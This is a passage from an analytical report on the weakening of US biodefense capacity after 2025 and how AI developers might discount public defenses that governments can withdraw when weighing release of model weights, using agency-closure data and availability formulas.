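These numbers are expert judgments of need, made without weighing competing priorities. CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* treats them as a funding request, but ASPR's cover letter says they don't replace the President's budget. The administration asked for much less. For 2027, the agencies estimated that BARDA needed $13.7 billion, about eight times the President's request.

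The shortfall is also somewhat overestimated, because it starts from the 2026 request and Congress provided more. Using the enacted amounts for BARDA and the stockpile would add about $675 million a year to projected funding, or $2 billion over fiscal 2027 to 2029, and reduce the shortfall to about $31.5 billion.

Most of that gap is older than the 2025 cuts. The five-year need was $4 billion higher in the previous edition, and ASPR says appropriations have never been enough to meet all the requirements. A developer that assumed American defenses were complete in 2024 would already have overestimated them. For example, the stockpile was due to take over up to 13 BARDA-supported products by 2029. It has taken over two, and ASPR warns that products without a commercial market may disappear if nobody pays to stock them.

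The publication schedule has slipped too. The law requires a new plan every March, but ASPR had last delivered one in March 2024. It has asked Congress to require one only every two years. Prashant Yadav of the Council on Foreign Relations told CIDRAP that the new plan lacks a cohesive course of action, and that agencies with overlapping duties pursue competing interests. The White House biosecurity staff's duties included settling such conflicts.

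### The White House's biosecurity staff

By the end of President Biden's term, as many as 30 people at the White House worked on biological security, according to three former officials who spoke anonymously to the Washington Post. The staff coordinated the federal agencies that deal with biological hazards and gave senior officials scientific advice. This work matters more because no single agency is responsible for biosecurity.

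The three officials and a fourth told the paper that the team shrank quickly after President Trump returned to office. Three sources said that at times nobody at the White House worked solely on biosecurity. They said those who filled in included a junior fellow without a security clearance, a part-time worker from RAND, two CIA employees with little experience in the field, and an Air Force doctor.

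These sources are all anonymous and may have reason to defend a team they worked with. But two of the original three had served both Presidents, and the White House official who answered the paper's questions didn't address the staffing claims, so the main account is probably right. The average loss of staff was smaller than the drop from "as many as 30" to "nobody", because those figures describe the team at its largest and at its lowest points.

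Two of the former officials said the White House also shut a National Security Council unit that worked on health security. Reorganizations broke up parts of the Department of Homeland Security and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that handled biological threats, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Intelligence staff help identify who might attack and with what, so losing them affects prevention as well as outbreak response.

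The Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, which Congress created to lead the response to a major outbreak, lost all its staff in 2025. The White House revived it in spring 2026 as Ebola spread in Africa. Its return shows that a President can restart an office quickly when the law that created it is still in force. But the new staff had to learn their jobs during an outbreak, when the government most needed experienced people. A deliberate attack might come with less warning than an Ebola epidemic on another continent.

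Paul Friedrichs, a retired Air Force general who led the pandemic office under Biden, said the cuts had "unquestionably" left the country less prepared. In *Protecting Americans from Biological Threats*, he presents the work of a bipartisan CSIS group that wants to "reverse the decline of the biodefense enterprise". The group's report, which The Republic of Agora (2026) republished, makes the main proposal for replacing the lost staff. It calls for a biopreparedness office within the National Security Council that could bring together the agencies' biodefense budgets. That would address Yadav's complaint about competing agencies, although a later President could still leave the office unstaffed.

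The revived pandemic office doesn't seem to have resolved concerns about the White House's biodefense capacity. On September 2, 2026, the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* still urged President Trump to restore that capacity and update national strategies.

### The change of priorities at NIAID

The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of NIH, pays for much of the early research behind new vaccines and drugs. In early 2026, about a third of its $6.6 billion budget, or around $2.2 billion, went to emerging infectious diseases and biodefense. That is roughly as much as BARDA's three main budget lines combined.

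NIAID told staff to remove "biodefense" and "pandemic preparedness" from its web pages, according to emails described in Scientific American's *Key NIH research institute told to remove references to 'pandemic preparedness'*, a republished *Nature* investigation from February 2026. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, had already confirmed the larger change publicly on January 30, when he described a "complete transformation" away from a model that put HIV, biodefense and pandemic preparedness first. NIAID would do more research on basic immunology and on infections that Americans already have.

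Emails and public statements by named officials are strong evidence that the policy changed, but the effect on research is less certain. Four anonymous employees said that NIH's deputy director had ordered a review of biodefense and pandemic grants, and that NIAID was likely to move money to other topics. NIH declined to describe its plans. ASPR's July estimate still puts NIH's needs for countermeasures at about $3.5 billion a year through 2029, which suggests that either NIH hasn't moved much money or the estimate doesn't account for the change.

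NIAID's leaders defended the new direction in a *Nature Medicine* commentary, writing that the institute's work had "clearly neither prevented the pandemic" nor spared Americans from very high excess deaths. This is true, but it is the wrong test for the research, which can reduce deaths even in a pandemic it didn't prevent. COVID-19 vaccines did reduce deaths, and Nahid Bhadelia, who directs Boston University's Center on Emerging Infectious Diseases, pointed out that earlier NIAID research helped scientists develop them in record time.

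John Powers, a senior adviser at NIAID, argued that people who eat better and exercise are less likely to become seriously ill. Bhadelia agreed that general health matters, since people with chronic conditions face more danger in a pandemic. But improving a whole population's health takes years, and it can't replace a vaccine or drug against an unfamiliar pathogen. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, said few other agencies have the money or facilities to fund this basic research if NIAID stops.

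NIH also lost almost 20% of its 2024 workforce of 21,000 to layoffs or voluntary departures by February 2026. That is about 4,000 employees across all of NIH, and the number who worked on biodefense isn't public. NIAID has had an acting director since the administration fired Jeanne Marrazzo, who had led it for less than two years. Her predecessor, Anthony Fauci, led it for 38 years.

### Dismissals and reinstatements at the CDC

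In March 2025, HHS announced plans to cut about 2,400 CDC jobs, and in June it recalled more than 400 of the CDC employees it had laid off. During the October government shutdown, it sent layoff notices to about 1,300 more, then withdrew roughly 700 of the notices within days.

A net staffing figure doesn't capture some of the damage from such reversals. A surveillance team that loses its staff in April and gets most of them back in June has missed two months of work, and some of its members may have taken other jobs. People who receive a mistaken layoff notice may also start looking for more secure jobs.

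The 2026 appropriations law requires HHS to maintain enough staff to carry out its legal duties. HHS also has to publish a detailed plan 60 days before moving CDC programs to another part of the department. Congress didn't set a minimum number of employees, so HHS still largely decides how many are enough.

### The late rules on synthetic DNA

In 2024, the Biden administration issued a policy meant to make companies screen customers who order genetic material that could be used to make a biological agent. President Trump ordered a revised version, due by August 2025, but it still hadn't appeared a year after that deadline. The Trump administration had also revoked a 2023 executive order on AI that called for stronger biological safeguards.

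A White House official told the Washington Post that the administration was strengthening the Biden policy, which the official called inadequate and technically limited. That criticism has some support. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers reported using AI to design digital versions of thousands of toxins that existing screening tools had missed, and they then helped patch the gaps. A policy that relied on the older tools would probably have needed revision under any President.

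But the need for better rules doesn't explain why they took so long, or why the administration cast doubt on the old policy before it had a replacement. One former official blamed the loss of experts, saying the administration had "kneecapped" its own ability to make lasting policy. This is plausible, but it again comes from an anonymous source, and disagreements between agencies or with industry could also have caused the delay.

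The government seems to have since imposed new rules on synthetic DNA orders, as *Science* reported. If these rules work, they will end a gap of more than a year. Companies could keep screening orders voluntarily during that time, but a buyer looking for a careless supplier had a better chance of finding one.

### The administration's case and the 2026 rebuilding

The administration says it has continued to take biological threats seriously. An official told the Washington Post that the White House had been developing policy for over a year, including in its AI Action Plan of summer 2025. President Trump told the United Nations in 2025 that he wanted to prevent biological weapons disasters and that AI could help. The administration has since issued a policy on dangerous gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter pathogens to study how they might become more harmful. Some scientists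 call the policy vague and fear it will block legitimate work.

ASPR's budget also reflects a different view of preparedness. The agency wants to remove duplication between federal and state programs and spend more on making medicines in the United States. By late December 2025, it had opened the first part of a national reserve of active drug ingredients, which its 2027 request would support through a larger Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense line. Domestic supplies of antibiotics would be valuable in an anthrax attack, especially during a trade dispute, but they would do little against a new virus for which no drug exists.

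The Pentagon is trying to use AI to develop defenses faster, with help from a former health official who led Operation Warp Speed, the first Trump administration's COVID-19 vaccine program. Researchers are analyzing billions of possible changes to antibodies to see which might work against new forms of the coronavirus. This could eventually shorten the early stages of drug design, but the health agencies would still do most of the later work for civilians.

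By August 2026, the White House was paying more attention to biological risks from AI. The Post reported that OpenAI had recently briefed the White House and about six agencies, citing a person familiar with the private meetings. It also cited a Politico report that the White House was starting an initiative with its cybersecurity office and a senior HHS official. OpenAI says it wants to give officials access to a version of its Rosalind model for biological defense. The company hosted more than 50 government experts at a meeting on the subject in July 2025, so contact continued even while the White House team was small.

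Briefings and a new initiative could help the government recover, but they don't show that it has rehired experienced staff. David Relman, a Stanford professor who worked on pandemic response in the Biden White House, said he was "getting very frustrated". Crystal Grant, a researcher at the Council on Strategic Risks, was more hopeful. She thought the worst dangers were still some way off, leaving time to prepare.

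### Budgets compared with working capacity

The evidence mostly supports the hypothesis that budgets held up better than the ability to do the work. The contrast is clearest in coordination, where the White House lost staff whose salaries made up very little of total spending. At ASPR's average civilian salary of about $163,000, a team of 30 would cost around $5 million a year in pay, or about 0.025% of a $20 billion biodefense budget. A developer who tracked only spending could miss the loss of the entire team.

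ASPR's own results suggest that it kept working through the upheaval elsewhere, which complicates the comparison. In fiscal 2025, BARDA's programs produced ten newly licensed countermeasures, against a target of four. The stockpile met all its targets, including those for accurate inventories and trained partners. ASPR also led a four-day exercise in moving patients with dangerous infections, involving more than 1,000 people from over 70 organizations.

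New licenses are a slow indicator, however, because a drug approved in 2025 reflects contracts and trials from years earlier. BARDA could cancel much of its early work and still report good results for some time. The number of manufacturers it helps may show a change sooner. BARDA gave technical help to 80 manufacturers in 2025, against a target of 75, but the target for 2026 is 45. ASPR might have lowered the target because it expected fewer contracts, fewer staff or a different kind of help.

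ASPR's published staffing figures appear to be planning figures, so the number of people actually at work could be quite different. They list the equivalent of 950 full-time employees in each of fiscal 2025, 2026 and 2027, with exactly 192 people in the top regular pay grade every year. Actual counts would probably vary as people join and leave.

Biodefense budgets have also been tested in only one full appropriations cycle. Congress rejected most of the proposed cuts for 2026, but the House bill for 2027 already moves toward the administration's position on hospital grants. If the final law follows that bill, hospitals could lose money and staff in the same year, and the appropriation itself might eliminate emergency planners' jobs.

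## How often public programs are lost and how fast they return

American governments were closing agencies and programs long before 2025. Almost 4% of the federal agencies created after the Second World War closed each year, and federal grants for state and local health preparedness lost about half their purchasing power in the 14 years after the 2001 anthrax letters. The 2025 cuts were unusual mainly because the executive branch made most of them within months and without a vote in Congress. Rebuilding can take anywhere from a few months to more than ten years, and a program often isn't working again until long after its funding returns.

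### The yearly rate of agency closures

*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) followed 426 US government agencies created from 1946 on and found that the government had closed 251 of them by the end of 1997. Political scientists had long assumed that agencies almost never close. Lewis checked this assumption against the *United States Government Manual*, an official directory with an appendix of closed agencies. He gives the share closed as 62%, but 251 out of 426 is 59%, the figure printed in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

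That share isn't a yearly risk, because some of the agencies had existed for 50 years by 1997 and others for only a few. Lewis's data cover 6,550 agency-years, counting one for each calendar year that each agency existed. The yearly rate is therefore

251 closures / 6,550 agency-years ≈ 3.8%.

At a constant closure rate of 3.8% a year, an agency would have about a 14% chance of closing during a four-year presidential term and a 32% chance within ten years. Half of all agencies would close within about 18 years.

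The real risk probably isn't constant. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, model politicians who learn only gradually whether an agency is failing and hesitate to close it because closure is costly and hard to undo. In their account, the risk doesn't simply fall as an agency gets older. They also found agencies were less likely to close when deficits were high, which is odd if governments close agencies mainly to save money.

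For someone relying on a public defense, 3.8% could be too high because Lewis counted an agency as terminated if it lost its name, location and some of its functions, even if much of its work continued elsewhere. Congress ended the National Biological Service as an independent agency, for example, but most of its staff and functions moved to the US Geological Survey. An outbreak surveillance program might survive such a move with little harm. The figure could also be too low, since the *Manual* leaves out small offices and individual programs, and an agency with no staff still counts as surviving. By that standard, the White House pandemic office would have counted as surviving throughout 2025.

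Individual programs are closer to what a developer relies on than whole agencies are, because BARDA can survive while one of its vaccine projects ends. *After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) followed every federal domestic program established between 1971 and 2003. It counted programs that ended separately from those that were restructured, and found that both outcomes were common. A Congress was more likely to end or cut a program if its partisan makeup differed a lot from that of the Congress that created the program.

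### Which agencies are most exposed

Lewis used a Cox model, which estimates how much each condition multiplies an agency's yearly risk of closure without assuming how that risk changes as the agency ages. The risk was about 67% higher under a president from a different party than the president in office when the agency began. It roughly doubled when one party held both Congress and the presidency. Agencies created by an act of Congress were about half as likely to close as those created by executive action.

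The risk was highest when one party had created an agency while controlling the whole government and the other party later gained full control. Lewis puts the combined increase at 236%, but multiplying the effects in his table, as this kind of model requires, gives a rate nearly five times as high as under a friendly president and divided government.

This roughly fits what happened to two biodefense bodies in 2025, when Republicans controlled Congress and the White House. A Republican Congress and president had created BARDA in 2006, and a Democratic Congress and president had created the pandemic office in December 2022. Under the model, the pandemic office would have been at higher risk, and it did lose its entire staff, while BARDA kept its budget. But two cases are weak evidence, and the model doesn't cover losses inside a surviving agency, such as the loss of BARDA's mRNA projects.

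Small, obscure agencies may also be easier to close. In 1995, Congress abolished the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on science. Bimber (1998), in *The Death of an Agency*, argues that Congress chose the office because of its tiny budget, low political visibility and lack of a constituency. The National Endowment for the Arts was a target in the same period but survived, probably because it had an active network of supporters. White House biosecurity staff resemble the first case. State preparedness grants are closer to the second, because every state has a health department that would notice the loss. (Lewis found no significant protection from having a separate line in the budget, his main measure of size, so size alone may matter less than these cases suggest.)

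The 1995–96 Congress is the nearest precedent for 2025. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that had pushed for the cuts, counted over 270 agencies, divisions, offices and programs that Congress shut down. Of 36 independent agencies on its own list that depended on annual appropriations, Congress ended 13 and cut another 12 by at least 10%. The 13 closures saved $3.6 billion over five years, or about $55 million a year each, so most were small. Congress made those cuts through legislation, which gave defenders time to organize, while a contractor who receives a same-day termination notice has no time to do so.

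Laws that don't need yearly funding seem to last longer. *How Long Do Policy Changes Matter*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates a half-life of about 50 years for policies decided in state referendums, compared with about 18 years for Lewis's agencies. The two samples are too different for a precise comparison, but part of the gap makes sense because opponents have to win a vote to repeal a law but can sometimes end a program by blocking its next appropriation.

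### Why preparedness attracts weak support

Preparedness has several political disadvantages. Its successes are hard to see, because nobody can point to an outbreak that didn't spread. Everyone benefits a little, so few people have a strong reason to campaign for it. The benefit may also come years after the official who funded it has left office.

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether American voters reward this spending. They combined county results from the 1988 to 2004 presidential elections with records of federal spending and disaster damage. They divided the spending into relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control. They estimated whether the president's party did better in a county when spending there rose in the three years before an election. They adjusted for permanent differences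 between counties and for national swings in each election.

Raising relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.8 percentage points of the vote there, or about one extra vote for every $27,000 spent. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote.

Healy and Malhotra also tested several explanations for why voters don't reward preparedness. Relief paid directly to individuals won votes, but collective relief, such as money for clearing debris, did not. This fits the idea that voters care less about benefits they share with everyone. The delay before benefits arrive was a weaker explanation, because voters didn't reward preparedness even when the government started and finished a project within one presidential term. Larger projects won no more votes than small ones, which is some evidence against the idea that voters overlook preparedness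 because it is hard to see, but the study didn't measure media coverage.

Preparedness spending saved more than it cost. A 1% increase in preparedness over two election cycles cost about $6.7 million and reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so this saved about $49.4 million, or $7.37 for each dollar spent. Healy and Malhotra estimated total savings of about $15 per dollar when they included later cycles, assuming a 4% interest rate and that preparedness loses 6% of its value each year.

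The $15 figure is often repeated but very uncertain. The standard error on the 0.105% estimate is 0.042, which alone gives a 95% range of roughly $3 to $27. The figure is also an average for past projects, and the next project might be worth less if governments have already chosen the most urgent ones. Most importantly, it is based on property and crop damage from floods, storms and similar disasters. The only health department program in the data was an emergency fund, which Healy and Malhotra classified as relief, so a developer can't use their estimate to work out what a dollar of biodefense is worth.

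Federal spending shifted toward relief, which voters rewarded, and away from preparedness. For each dollar of relief, the government spent 28 cents on preparedness in the years before the 1988 election and 5 cents in the years before the 2004 election. Without firefighter grants, which were mostly a response to terrorism, the 2004 figure falls to 1 cent. From 1985 to 2010, preparedness received 3% of federal disaster spending, according to WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021).

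In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) dispute the idea that voters don't value preparedness. They point out that Healy and Malhotra measured election results, not what people wanted. Their own surveys covered 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023, and asked about epidemics as well as natural disasters. In the first survey, 69% would put prevention ahead of relief, and 20% would do the reverse. Prevention kept its lead after respondents read arguments for both sides, and a strong majority of Trump voters also preferred it.

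People may answer surveys in ways that make them look sensible, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. Ballot measures on disaster prevention passed about as often as other measures. The survey participants weren't a random sample of Americans, but the results would have to be badly wrong to overturn a 49-point lead.

The two studies are compatible if voters like prevention but rarely know who funded it. In one experiment, Gilens and colleagues told respondents whether an imaginary governor had increased spending on prevention or relief, and respondents favored candidates who spent more on prevention. In a real election, few people could say whether their governor had hired more disease investigators. Politicians may also misjudge public opinion. Gilens and colleagues cite research showing that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than prevention.

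Weak electoral rewards for preparedness may therefore be easier to change than public indifference would be. If a health department publicized a proposed cut, many people might oppose it. But an official would still lose few votes by canceling a contract if few people heard about it, even if surveys showed strong public support for preparedness.

### Funding after anthrax, influenza, Ebola and COVID-19

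Health officials often complain that preparedness funding surges after a crisis and then fades. The clearest example came after the 2001 anthrax letters, when Congress greatly expanded the CDC's grants to state and local health departments. Those grants now support laboratory testing, disease surveillance and emergency management in 62 states, cities and territories, according to Trust for America's Health (2026), a public health advocacy group.

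The table uses the Hospital Preparedness Program's 2025 budget and figures that HSToday took from an earlier Trust for America's Health report. The last column shows these amounts adjusted for inflation with the Consumer Price Index.

| Program | Fiscal year | Dollars at the time | Approximate 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| State and local preparedness grants | 2002 | $940 million | $1,680 million |
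| State and local preparedness grants | 2016 | $651 million | $870 million |
| Hospital Preparedness Program | 2004 | $515 million | $880 million |
| Hospital Preparedness Program | 2016 | $255 million | $340 million |
| Hospital Preparedness Program | 2025 | $240 million | $240 million |

After inflation, the state and local grants fell by about 48% in 14 years, or 4.6% a year on average. The hospital program lost 61% in 12 years and 73% by 2025. The surge and decline were real, since the peaks came soon after the attacks and neither program was close to its peak in 2016. But measuring from the peak year makes any decline look worse, and an advocacy group has reason to start there.

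Grants to individual states changed less smoothly than these averages suggest. *Public Health Preparedness*, a CDC report, lists the grants by state through 2007. Alabama's fell 17% between 2003 and 2004, rose for two years, then fell again. Arizona's grew 21% between 2002 and 2006. A health department could have trouble keeping specialists through changes like these, even in years when national funding was stable.

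Congress mostly responded to later crises with temporary money. It provided about $7.7 billion in emergency funds for the 2009 influenza pandemic (roughly $11.5 billion in 2025 dollars) and $5.4 billion for Ebola in December 2014 (roughly $7.3 billion). Much larger packages followed for COVID-19. The Congressional Research Service notes that the CDC often receives such one-time supplements in addition to its regular budget. A health department can use them to buy equipment or hire people on short contracts, but may have to let those people go when the money runs out.

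The regular budget changed much less. The CDC's core public health funding stayed between about $6.5 billion and $8 billion from fiscal 2011 to 2021, while prices rose about 20%. It then grew to about $9.2 billion by 2023 and has been roughly flat since. If it started near the top of the earlier range, it grew about 15%, but prices rose 12% in those two years and another 6% by 2025. The core budget therefore bought about as much in 2025 as in 2021, so the pandemic apparently led to almost no lasting increase in real terms.

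The claim about surge and decline is mostly right, but funding declines in two ways. Emergency money ends on schedule, often within a few years, while regular funding loses value slowly and rarely falls to zero. Total spending in 2021 was a poor measure of the country's lasting defenses because it included a great deal of money that was due to expire.

### Restoration times

A lost program may get its money or permission back well before its work resumes. In the examples below, the gap ranged from a few weeks to ten years.

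| Capacity | When it was lost | Money or permission to restart | State of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| US military adenovirus vaccine | Production stopped in 1996; supplies ran out in 1999 | Contract with a new maker in 2001 | Approved and back in use in 2011 |
| Canada's international outbreak alerts | May 2019 | Summer 2020 | Alerts resumed in August 2020 |
| Trial of Moderna's H5 flu vaccine | Federal funding canceled in May 2025 | CEPI funding in December 2025 | Trial began in April 2026 |
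| White House pandemic office | 2025 | Spring 2026 | Reopened with new staff |
| CISA's workforce | First months of 2025 | Hiring under way by November 2026 | Still nearly 1,000 people below January 2025 |

The adenovirus vaccine protected military recruits from a virus that spreads easily in barracks and can cause pneumonia. Its only manufacturer stopped making it after the company and the Defense Department failed to agree on paying for improvements to the plant. The military then used up its remaining stock, and recruits had no vaccine for about 12 years. Funding returned relatively early in that period. But although the technology was decades old and the vaccine was known to work, a new manufacturer had to build a production line, reproduce the old process, run trials and win FDA approval.

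An mRNA vaccine could probably return faster if its maker's plants stay open. Moderna's H5 trial began about four months after the replacement money arrived, but the delay would have been much longer if the company had also closed its plants.

Canada's alerts came from the Global Public Health Intelligence Network, which scans news and other public sources for signs of outbreaks. The network stopped issuing alerts after managers began requiring senior approval, and it issued none about COVID-19. It could restart quickly because its systems and some of its analysts were still there. A network that had dismissed its analysts would need to recruit and train replacements, and the gap in its records would make it harder to tell whether a given winter's illnesses were unusual.

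A hiring announcement is an especially poor sign that staff capacity has returned. CISA expected hiring to take a year, not counting the time new employees would need to become as useful as those who left. Recalling laid-off staff, as the CDC did in 2025, is much faster, but it works best before they have found other jobs. A short delay in reversing a cut can therefore delay recovery by much longer.

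Of these losses, the loss of supplier trust is the hardest to put dates on. A company investing its own money in reliance on a new federal contract would be a better sign of recovery than Moderna's deal with CEPI, which doesn't show that Moderna would trust HHS again. The adenovirus vaccine's original manufacturer never resumed production, and the Defense Department had to start over with another company.

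These cases aren't a representative sample, so they can't give a reliable average restoration time. They suggest that reversing an administrative decision can take months, rebuilding a workforce a year or more, and replacing a closed vaccine line as long as a decade.

### Preparedness outside the United States

European health preparedness has also lost money soon after a crisis. In September 2021, the European Commission created the Health Emergency Preparedness and Response Authority (HERA), which develops and buys medical countermeasures, much as BARDA and the American stockpile do. About €6 billion was planned for HERA for 2022 to 2027. In February 2024, European leaders took €1 billion from EU4Health, a €5.3 billion program that funds part of HERA's work, as they looked for money for Ukraine and other priorities. They made this cut even though the European Union plans its budget seven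 years at a time, which had seemed to make HERA less exposed to annual politics.

The European cut was still easier to foresee than many of the American ones. Leaders negotiated it in public and spread it over 2025 to 2027, so officials had time to choose which projects to protect. A long budget period seems to have made the loss slower and more orderly without preventing it.

In Britain, new ministers have often closed agencies that their predecessors created. Between 1989 and 2012, this pattern was stronger for agencies that attracted a lot of media attention, so publicity doesn't always protect an agency. Agencies that missed their performance targets were no more likely to close, and their replacements performed no better than the agencies that closed. In August 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the British government announced that it would abolish Public Health England. Its health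 protection work moved to a new agency, now called the UK Health Security Agency. Lewis would probably have counted this as a termination, although British laboratories kept testing for the virus throughout.

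## How much a defense that can be withdrawn should count

People can keep using published weights long after a government withdraws a public defense. A developer should therefore credit a defense for the protection expected over the whole time people will use the model, rather than for how well it works on release day.

House buyers reason this way about a levee that a town maintains from its yearly budget. A buyer with a thirty-year mortgage cares about both the levee's condition on the day of the sale and whether the town will keep paying for it. The chance that the town will stop makes the levee worth somewhat less than one that needs no upkeep, but it still has value.

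### Average availability

Let L be the expected harm each year without any defense (the H of the earlier formula), and c the share of it that the defense prevents while it works. Let A be the defense's average availability, meaning the share of the period during which it works. Then

residual harm = L × (1 − cA).

A developer that looks only at release day is in effect setting A to 1.

Reliability engineers estimate A for equipment that breaks down and returns to service after repair. Golay (2005), in *Risk-Informed Operational Decision Management (RIODM)*, a lecture for nuclear engineering students at MIT, derives it from a failure rate and a repair rate. For a public defense, let d be the yearly rate at which a government withdraws a working defense, and r the yearly rate at which it restores a withdrawn one. If P is the probability that the defense is working at a given moment, then

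yearly change in P = r(1 − P) − dP.

Restorations raise P and withdrawals lower it. If the defense is working on release day, P starts at 1, and after t years it is

P(t) = r/(d + r) + [d/(d + r)] × e^(−(d + r)t).

Averaging P over the first T years gives

A = r/(d + r) + [d/((d + r)²T)] × (1 − e^(−(d + r)T)).

As an illustration, take d = 0.1 and r = 0.25. A working defense then lasts ten years on average, and restoring it takes four. These are assumptions, since the historical record (agency closures of about 4% a year, and restorations that took anywhere from weeks to a decade) is too mixed to settle either rate. Over ten years,

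A = 0.714 + 0.079 ≈ 0.79.

The probability that the defense is working falls to 92% after one year, 76% after five and 72% after ten, and would eventually settle at 71%. Using 71% for the first decade would be slightly too pessimistic, because the defense starts out working.

With L = 100 units of harm a year, the residual harm depends on c as follows.

| Share prevented while the defense works (c) | Residual harm if it always works | Residual harm with A ≈ 0.79 |
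|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 52 |
| 80% | 20 | 37 |
| 95% | 5 | 25 |

Durability matters more for a stronger defense, because its withdrawal exposes people to more harm. Expected harm is about 1.3 times the developer's release-day estimate for the 60% defense and almost five times the estimate for the 95% defense. A developer relying on one excellent vaccine program therefore has more reason to study that program's politics than a developer relying on a mediocre one.

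With a 60% defense in place, the developer in the earlier example would publish the weights if it considered only conditions on release day, because 40 is well below its limit of 50. The expected figure of 52 is just over the limit, so small changes in the assumptions could reverse the decision.

### What the estimate depends on

The table shows average availability over ten years for other rates, with the residual harm for a 60% defense in brackets.

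| How long the defense lasts, on average | Restored in 1 year | Restored in 4 years | Restored in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 0.97 (42) | 0.91 (46) | 0.87 (48) |
| 10 years | 0.92 (45) | 0.79 (52) | 0.72 (57) |
| 4 years | 0.82 (51) | 0.60 (64) | 0.48 (71) |

Quick restoration can make up for frequent withdrawal. A defense that lasts four years but returns within one is slightly more available than a defense that lasts ten years and takes four to rebuild. The length of the period matters less. With the original rates, extending it from ten years to twenty lowers A only from 0.79 to 0.76.

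The formula also assumes that both rates stay constant. Adams (2017), in *Formulas*, a NASA reference sheet on availability, considers constant rates suitable when failures come mainly from random external stresses. Political withdrawals are less random, because they are more likely after a change of party, as Lewis found for agencies, and elections have fixed dates. A developer publishing a few months before an election may face a higher risk of early withdrawal than the formula implies.

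Many cuts are also partial. If a withdrawal only halves the defense's effect, the residual in the main example is 46 instead of 52. This is probably closer to what happened to many American programs in 2025, when agencies lost staff or projects but kept operating.

The estimate could be too low if attackers time their attacks for when a defense is down. A group might, for example, wait for a cut to disease surveillance. If the underlying harm doubled whenever the defense was down, the average residual would rise from 52 to about 73. There is no evidence that attackers plan this way, and some losses, such as an office the White House quietly leaves empty, would be hard for them to notice.

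The average of 52 units a year also doesn't show how uneven the harm would be. Expected harm is 40 units a year while the defense works and 100 while it doesn't. With d = 0.1, the chance of at least one withdrawal within ten years is 63%. A developer unwilling to accept more than 50 units in any year needs to consider that chance as well as the average.

### Withdrawals with a shared cause

Developers usually rely on several public defenses, and one political decision can weaken more than one of them. Suppose two defenses each stop 80% of the harm that reaches them, and each works equally well on whatever the other misses. If both are always present, they leave 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the harm. If each is available 80% of the time, the share that remains depends on whether the government withdraws them separately or together.

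| Situation | Harm left | Share of time, separate withdrawals | Share of time, joint withdrawals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both working | 4% | 64% | 80% |
| One working | 20% | 32% | 0% |
| Neither working | 100% | 4% | 20% |
| Average harm left | | About 13% | About 23% |

Each defense has the same 80% availability in both cases, so a developer that checked them one at a time wouldn't see the difference.

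Engineers call this a common cause failure, which IAEA, the United Nations nuclear agency, defines as several components failing from shared root causes. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), on lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, separates the shared cause from the independent ones. Let s be the probability that a shared cause has disabled both defenses, and let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that each is down for its own reasons when the shared cause is absent. Then

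probability that both are down = s + (1 − s) × q₁ × q₂.

If two defenses are each down 10% of the time, independently of each other, both are down 1% of the time. Adding a shared cause that disables both 5% of the time raises this to about 6%, so a fairly small shared cause can account for most of the risk. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly reports that a greater potential for common cause failure often contributes substantially to the risk from a deficiency at a nuclear plant.

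AI safeguards can have the same problem. In an example from *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail once in ten billion times if their failures were independent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) criticizes people for recommending layers of security controls without working out what each layer is worth.

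American biodefenses share some obvious causes of failure. The CDC, BARDA, the FDA and NIH all answer to one health secretary, and a single lapse in appropriations can affect all of them. The mRNA cancellations, the CDC layoffs and the departure of the White House's biosecurity staff happened under one administration in one year. But the losses weren't uniform, since Congress kept BARDA's budget. If a shared cause accounted for half of each defense's downtime in the example above, the average remaining harm would be about 18%, roughly midway between the two results.

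Engineers remedy this by using barriers that differ in technology or power source. Public defenses can differ in who pays for them. CEPI's funding for Moderna's H5 trial, for example, doesn't depend on an American appropriation, so the trial and the CDC's surveillance are less likely to stop together.

### Hosted models after a cut

Withdrawing a defense does less damage if the model is hosted, because the provider can restrict it. In the main example, a cut adds 60 units of expected harm a year. Suppose the provider restricts the model three months after the cut, bringing the harm back to 40 units a year or less. The cut then causes about 15 extra units of harm. If the weights are public and rebuilding the defense takes four years, the cut causes 240.

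These rates imply an average of about 0.8 withdrawals over the decade. The hosted model's residual harm would be about 41 units a year, compared with 52 for open weights. The hosted model's provider can give the defense almost full credit because it relies on the defense only until it can react to a withdrawal.

The advantage depends on how quickly the provider reacts. A response after one year instead of three months would allow 60 extra units of harm, and a provider that never responded would do no better than one that had published the weights. None of the frameworks discussed earlier lists a cut to public defenses as a trigger for reassessment. The provider would also lose revenue by restricting a popular model, and could talk itself into waiting to see whether Congress restored the money. Three months is therefore a reasonable goal, but not a safe assumption about what companies would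 do now.

If the model is restricted, scientists who use it for harmless work could lose access for years because of a budget decision they had no part in. A full comparison has to include both this loss from hosting the model and the extra harm from releasing it openly.

### Option value

Economists use "option value" for what a decision maker gives up by acting irreversibly before learning more. Arrow and Fisher (1974) developed the idea for natural areas in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. They called it quasi-option value or an irreversibility effect, partly because "option value" already had another meaning tied to risk aversion.

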